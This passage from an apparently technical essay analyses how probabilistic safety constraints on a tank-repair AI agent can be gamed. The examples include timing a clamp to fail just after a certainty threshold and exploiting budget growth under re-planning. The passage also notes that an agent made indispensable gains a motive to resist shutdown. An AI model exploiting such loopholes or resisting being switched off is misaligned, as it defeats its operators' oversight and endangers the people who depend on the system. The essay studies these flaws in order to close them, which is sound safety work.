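A floor on the required certainty prevents an agent from passing by delaying a certain violation. A clamp that is bound to fall off has an available certainty of zero, so it fails under the schedule that falls to 0.5, however late it falls off. But from about day 1,390 that schedule allows a 49% chance of breaking the limit, so an agent could fit a clamp that holds until then and has a 49% chance of falling off that day. If nothing else can go wrong, the available certainty stays at 0.51 afterwards and the plan passes indefinitely. The ordinary repair, whose certainty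 fades without the agent intending it, no longer meets the required certainty on day 1,341. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would extend the ordinary repair's time to 12.6 years, but would let an agent plan for a 90% chance of a violation.

The required certainty could also stay fixed for irreversible effects and fall only for those that someone can undo. Doubt about distant dates is tolerable partly because people will be able to correct mistakes when they see them, but they couldn't correct the permanent contamination of a tank. Suppose the designer requires a certainty of 0.99 for anything that could lead to irreversible harm. The repair meets this requirement for 20 days, so the rule allows it if someone fits a full-strength seal within that time. This gives the operators a maintenance deadline, which they may find easier to work with than a probability for year five.

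This addition depends heavily on how the designer decides which effects are irreversible. A weak seal, for example, is easy to replace until contamination occurs. If the designer classes the seal as a reversible effect and overlooks the contamination it can lead to, the looser rule applies. An agent can also repeat a reversible harm indefinitely. Still, this seems the best of these additions for severe outcomes, because it keeps the required certainty high where waiting for better information doesn't help.

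Checking the plan again as time passes seems like the most natural remedy, but whether it helps depends on what happens to the budget between checks. A violation planned for day 1,000 counts little against the budget today. By day 900 it is only 100 days away and counts for more, so a plan that was within the budget now exceeds it.

Yan and colleagues re-plan at every step but let the budget change. After each step, the controller sets the new budget to whatever its previous plan now needs, given the latest disturbance. This ensures that it always has at least one permitted plan. They prove that the budgets satisfy

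$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1}] \le b_t - (\text{amount used at } t),$$

so a budget that the controller doesn't use can grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step on average. The original constraint, measured from day zero, still holds. But a budget of 0.1 can grow to $0.1/0.99^{230} \approx 1.01$ by day 230, which is just enough for one certain violation. The re-planning keeps the agent to its original promise, and the loophole was part of that promise.

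Alternatively, the designer could reset the budget to 0.1 at every check. A plan in which the clamp falls off on day 1,000 would then fail the check on day 313, when the permanent violation is 687 days away, and the agent would have to reinforce the seal or find another remedy. This closes the loophole for any effect that the agent can still prevent when the check fails, but the check comes too late if the agent has already started something that nobody can stop.

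Under a fixed budget, an unusually large disturbance can leave a system in a state from which no plan stays within the budget. The rule doesn't specify what the agent should do then, so the agent needs a fallback, such as stopping and calling the staff. Yan and colleagues note that with unbounded disturbances it is not generally possible to guarantee both that a permitted plan always exists and that the constraint holds at every step, so they let the budget change.

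Renewing the budget also weakens the limit on total violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady violation probability of 0.001 per day uses exactly 0.1 at every check. Over ten years, that allows 3.65 days of violations on average. If the agent's remedy is always to refit the clamp for another two years, the plant comes to depend on the agent, and the agent then has a reason to resist being switched off. The operators would do better to require a remedy that lasts without the agent.

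### Certificates with a fixed failure probability

Some recent work on monitoring AI systems keeps the required certainty constant and renews the evidence. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, consider a deployed model whose inputs change over time, so that it may become less accurate without anyone noticing. Their system looks at a window of the $N$ most recent cases, asks for the correct answers to a random sample of them, and calculates an upper bound $U_t$ on the average error $R_t$ in that window. With a chosen failure probability $\delta$, the bound satisfies

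$$P(R_t \le U_t \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } T) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

If $U_t$ is above a threshold, the system stops making predictions or hands them to a person, and may then retrain the model or restore an earlier version. It requests more answers when other signals suggest that the inputs have changed. In tests on two image benchmarks and an artificial data stream, Lamaakal and colleagues report almost no safety violations with moderate overhead.

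The single $\delta$ covers all $T$ checks together, unlike a schedule that treats each date separately. Lamaakal and colleagues get this from a confidence sequence, a type of bound that remains valid however often someone checks it. Dividing $\delta$ equally among the checks is a simpler way to get the same kind of guarantee. With $\delta = 0.05$ and one check a day for a year, each check is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/365.

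When the budget is divided among more checks, the number of answers needed per check grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks. With a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), 100 answers are enough to estimate the average error to within 0.12 at a failure probability of 0.05 for a single check. Keeping that precision and the same total failure probability across daily checks takes about 300 answers per check for one year and about 375 for ten years.

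These certificates can't help the tank-repair agent in the same way, because each describes a window that is already over, for which the correct answers exist, and the agent needs to know about next year before it acts. The system of Lamaakal and colleagues would detect the harm after it began. That could be useful to an agent that repairs many tanks, since a rise in contamination at the first hundred would stop it from weakening the seal on the next one, though the first hundred seals would still be weak.

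### Certificates that lose credit

Another proposal from 2026 lets the value of old evidence decay. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, ties an AI agent's economic permissions, such as accepting contracts or starting sub-agents, to its scores on robustness tests. A score counts for less as time passes:

$$\text{effective score} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t} \times \text{certified score},$$

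where $\Delta t$ is the time since the test and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. When the effective score drops below the threshold for a permission, the agent has to pass the tests again. It also faces random audits, which become more likely the longer it has gone without one.

With a certified score of 1, a threshold of 0.95 and $\lambda = 0.0005$ per day, the permission lapses after 103 days. The calculation is the same as for the repair under a fixed requirement, although a robustness score isn't a probability. In both cases the credit falls while the requirement stays fixed. A certainty schedule lowers the requirement instead, so the agent can keep a permission it would otherwise lose.

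Baxi's decay and a certainty schedule can work together because they concern different times. The decay determines whether an agent may act today based on an old test, while the schedule determines how certain an agent acting today must be about later dates. An operator could reasonably require a recent test and still tolerate doubt about year five. However, letting a certificate lapse only prevents new actions and does not repair a seal that the agent weakened while the certificate was valid.

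Exponential decay is steepest at the start and slows afterwards. Baxi wrongly writes that the exponential form makes the decay slow at first, so that people trust recent certificates, and then faster. With $\lambda = 0.01$ per day, the score loses 9.5 percentage points in the first ten days but only 3.5 in the ten days after day 100. It loses the same fraction of its remaining value each day.

A designer who wants the shape Baxi describes could use $e^{-(\lambda \Delta t)^2}$, which loses one percentage point in the first ten days and 8.5 between days 60 and 70. With a threshold of 0.95, a perfect certificate would last 22 days instead of 5. The schedule implied by a discounted budget, $1 - b/\gamma^t$, also falls slowly at first and then faster. The mistake doesn't undermine the idea of making old certificates expire, but anyone who relied on Baxi's description would expect a grace period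 that the original formula doesn't provide.

### Less certainty or less harm

The discount in $\gamma^t\,P(\text{violation at } t)$ could mean that a later violation matters less, or that the agent is allowed to be less sure of avoiding it. The two readings are numerically equivalent as long as every violation is equally bad, but they differ once violations vary in size.

An agent has two plans that could cause harm on day 1,825, five years after the repair. One is certain to break the limit slightly, causing one unit of harm, and the other has a 45% chance of causing ten billion units. The schedule that falls to 0.5 requires a certainty of about 0.503 on that day. It forbids the mild plan, which has no chance of staying within the limit, and allows the disastrous one, which has a 0.55 chance. If expected harm is instead discounted at 0.99 per day, the mild plan counts for about 0.00000001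 units and the disastrous one for about 49, so any budget between these numbers allows the mild plan and forbids the disastrous one.

Neither pair of verdicts is acceptable for an agent that could cause a disaster. Discounting takes the size of the harm into account, but it also lets distant harm become negligible. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a harm that comes 1,375 days later must be a million times larger to count the same. A certainty schedule ignores size unless it has a cap on the ratio or separate limits for severe outcomes.

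Discounting the harm and lowering the required certainty also need different justifications. To discount the harm, a designer has to argue that contaminated water in five years is less bad than contaminated water tomorrow, even though the people who drink it would be just as ill, or that the tank may not be in use by then. Lowering the required certainty is easier to defend because it rests on what the agent can know. An agent that had to be 95% sure of its effects in twenty years could do almost nothing, and would be kept from many things that people do every day without being reckless.

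But if the required certainty falls with time because the agent knows less about the distant future, the schedule should depend on what the agent can know as well as the date. For example, an agent that builds a clamp to fall off on day 1,000 knows what will happen that day about as well as it knows what will happen tomorrow, so a schedule based only on the date gives it leeway it doesn't need.

One possible repair is to compare certainties. Let $a(t)$ be the available certainty for the agent's plan and $a_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the available certainty for a careful way of doing the same task, and require

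$$a(t) \ge 0.95\,a_{\text{ref}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If careful engineers who used the faster repair would also face the 1 in 2,000 daily chance of later damage, then $a_{\text{ref}}(t) = e^{-0.0005t}$ and the faster repair always passes. The plan with the clamp fails from the day the clamp falls off, whenever that is, because its available certainty is then zero. The version with a 49% chance of failure also fails, at least while it faces the same later damage as the careful repair, so no floor is necessary.

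The reference has to be a way of doing the task. Using inaction as the reference would bring back the fixed requirement of 0.95, because doing nothing always has an impact ratio of 1 and a certainty of 1. Someone also has to choose the reference well, for the same reason that a quantilizer needs a good base distribution. If every known way of repairing the pump is reckless, an equally reckless agent passes unless a separate cap on the ratio stops it.
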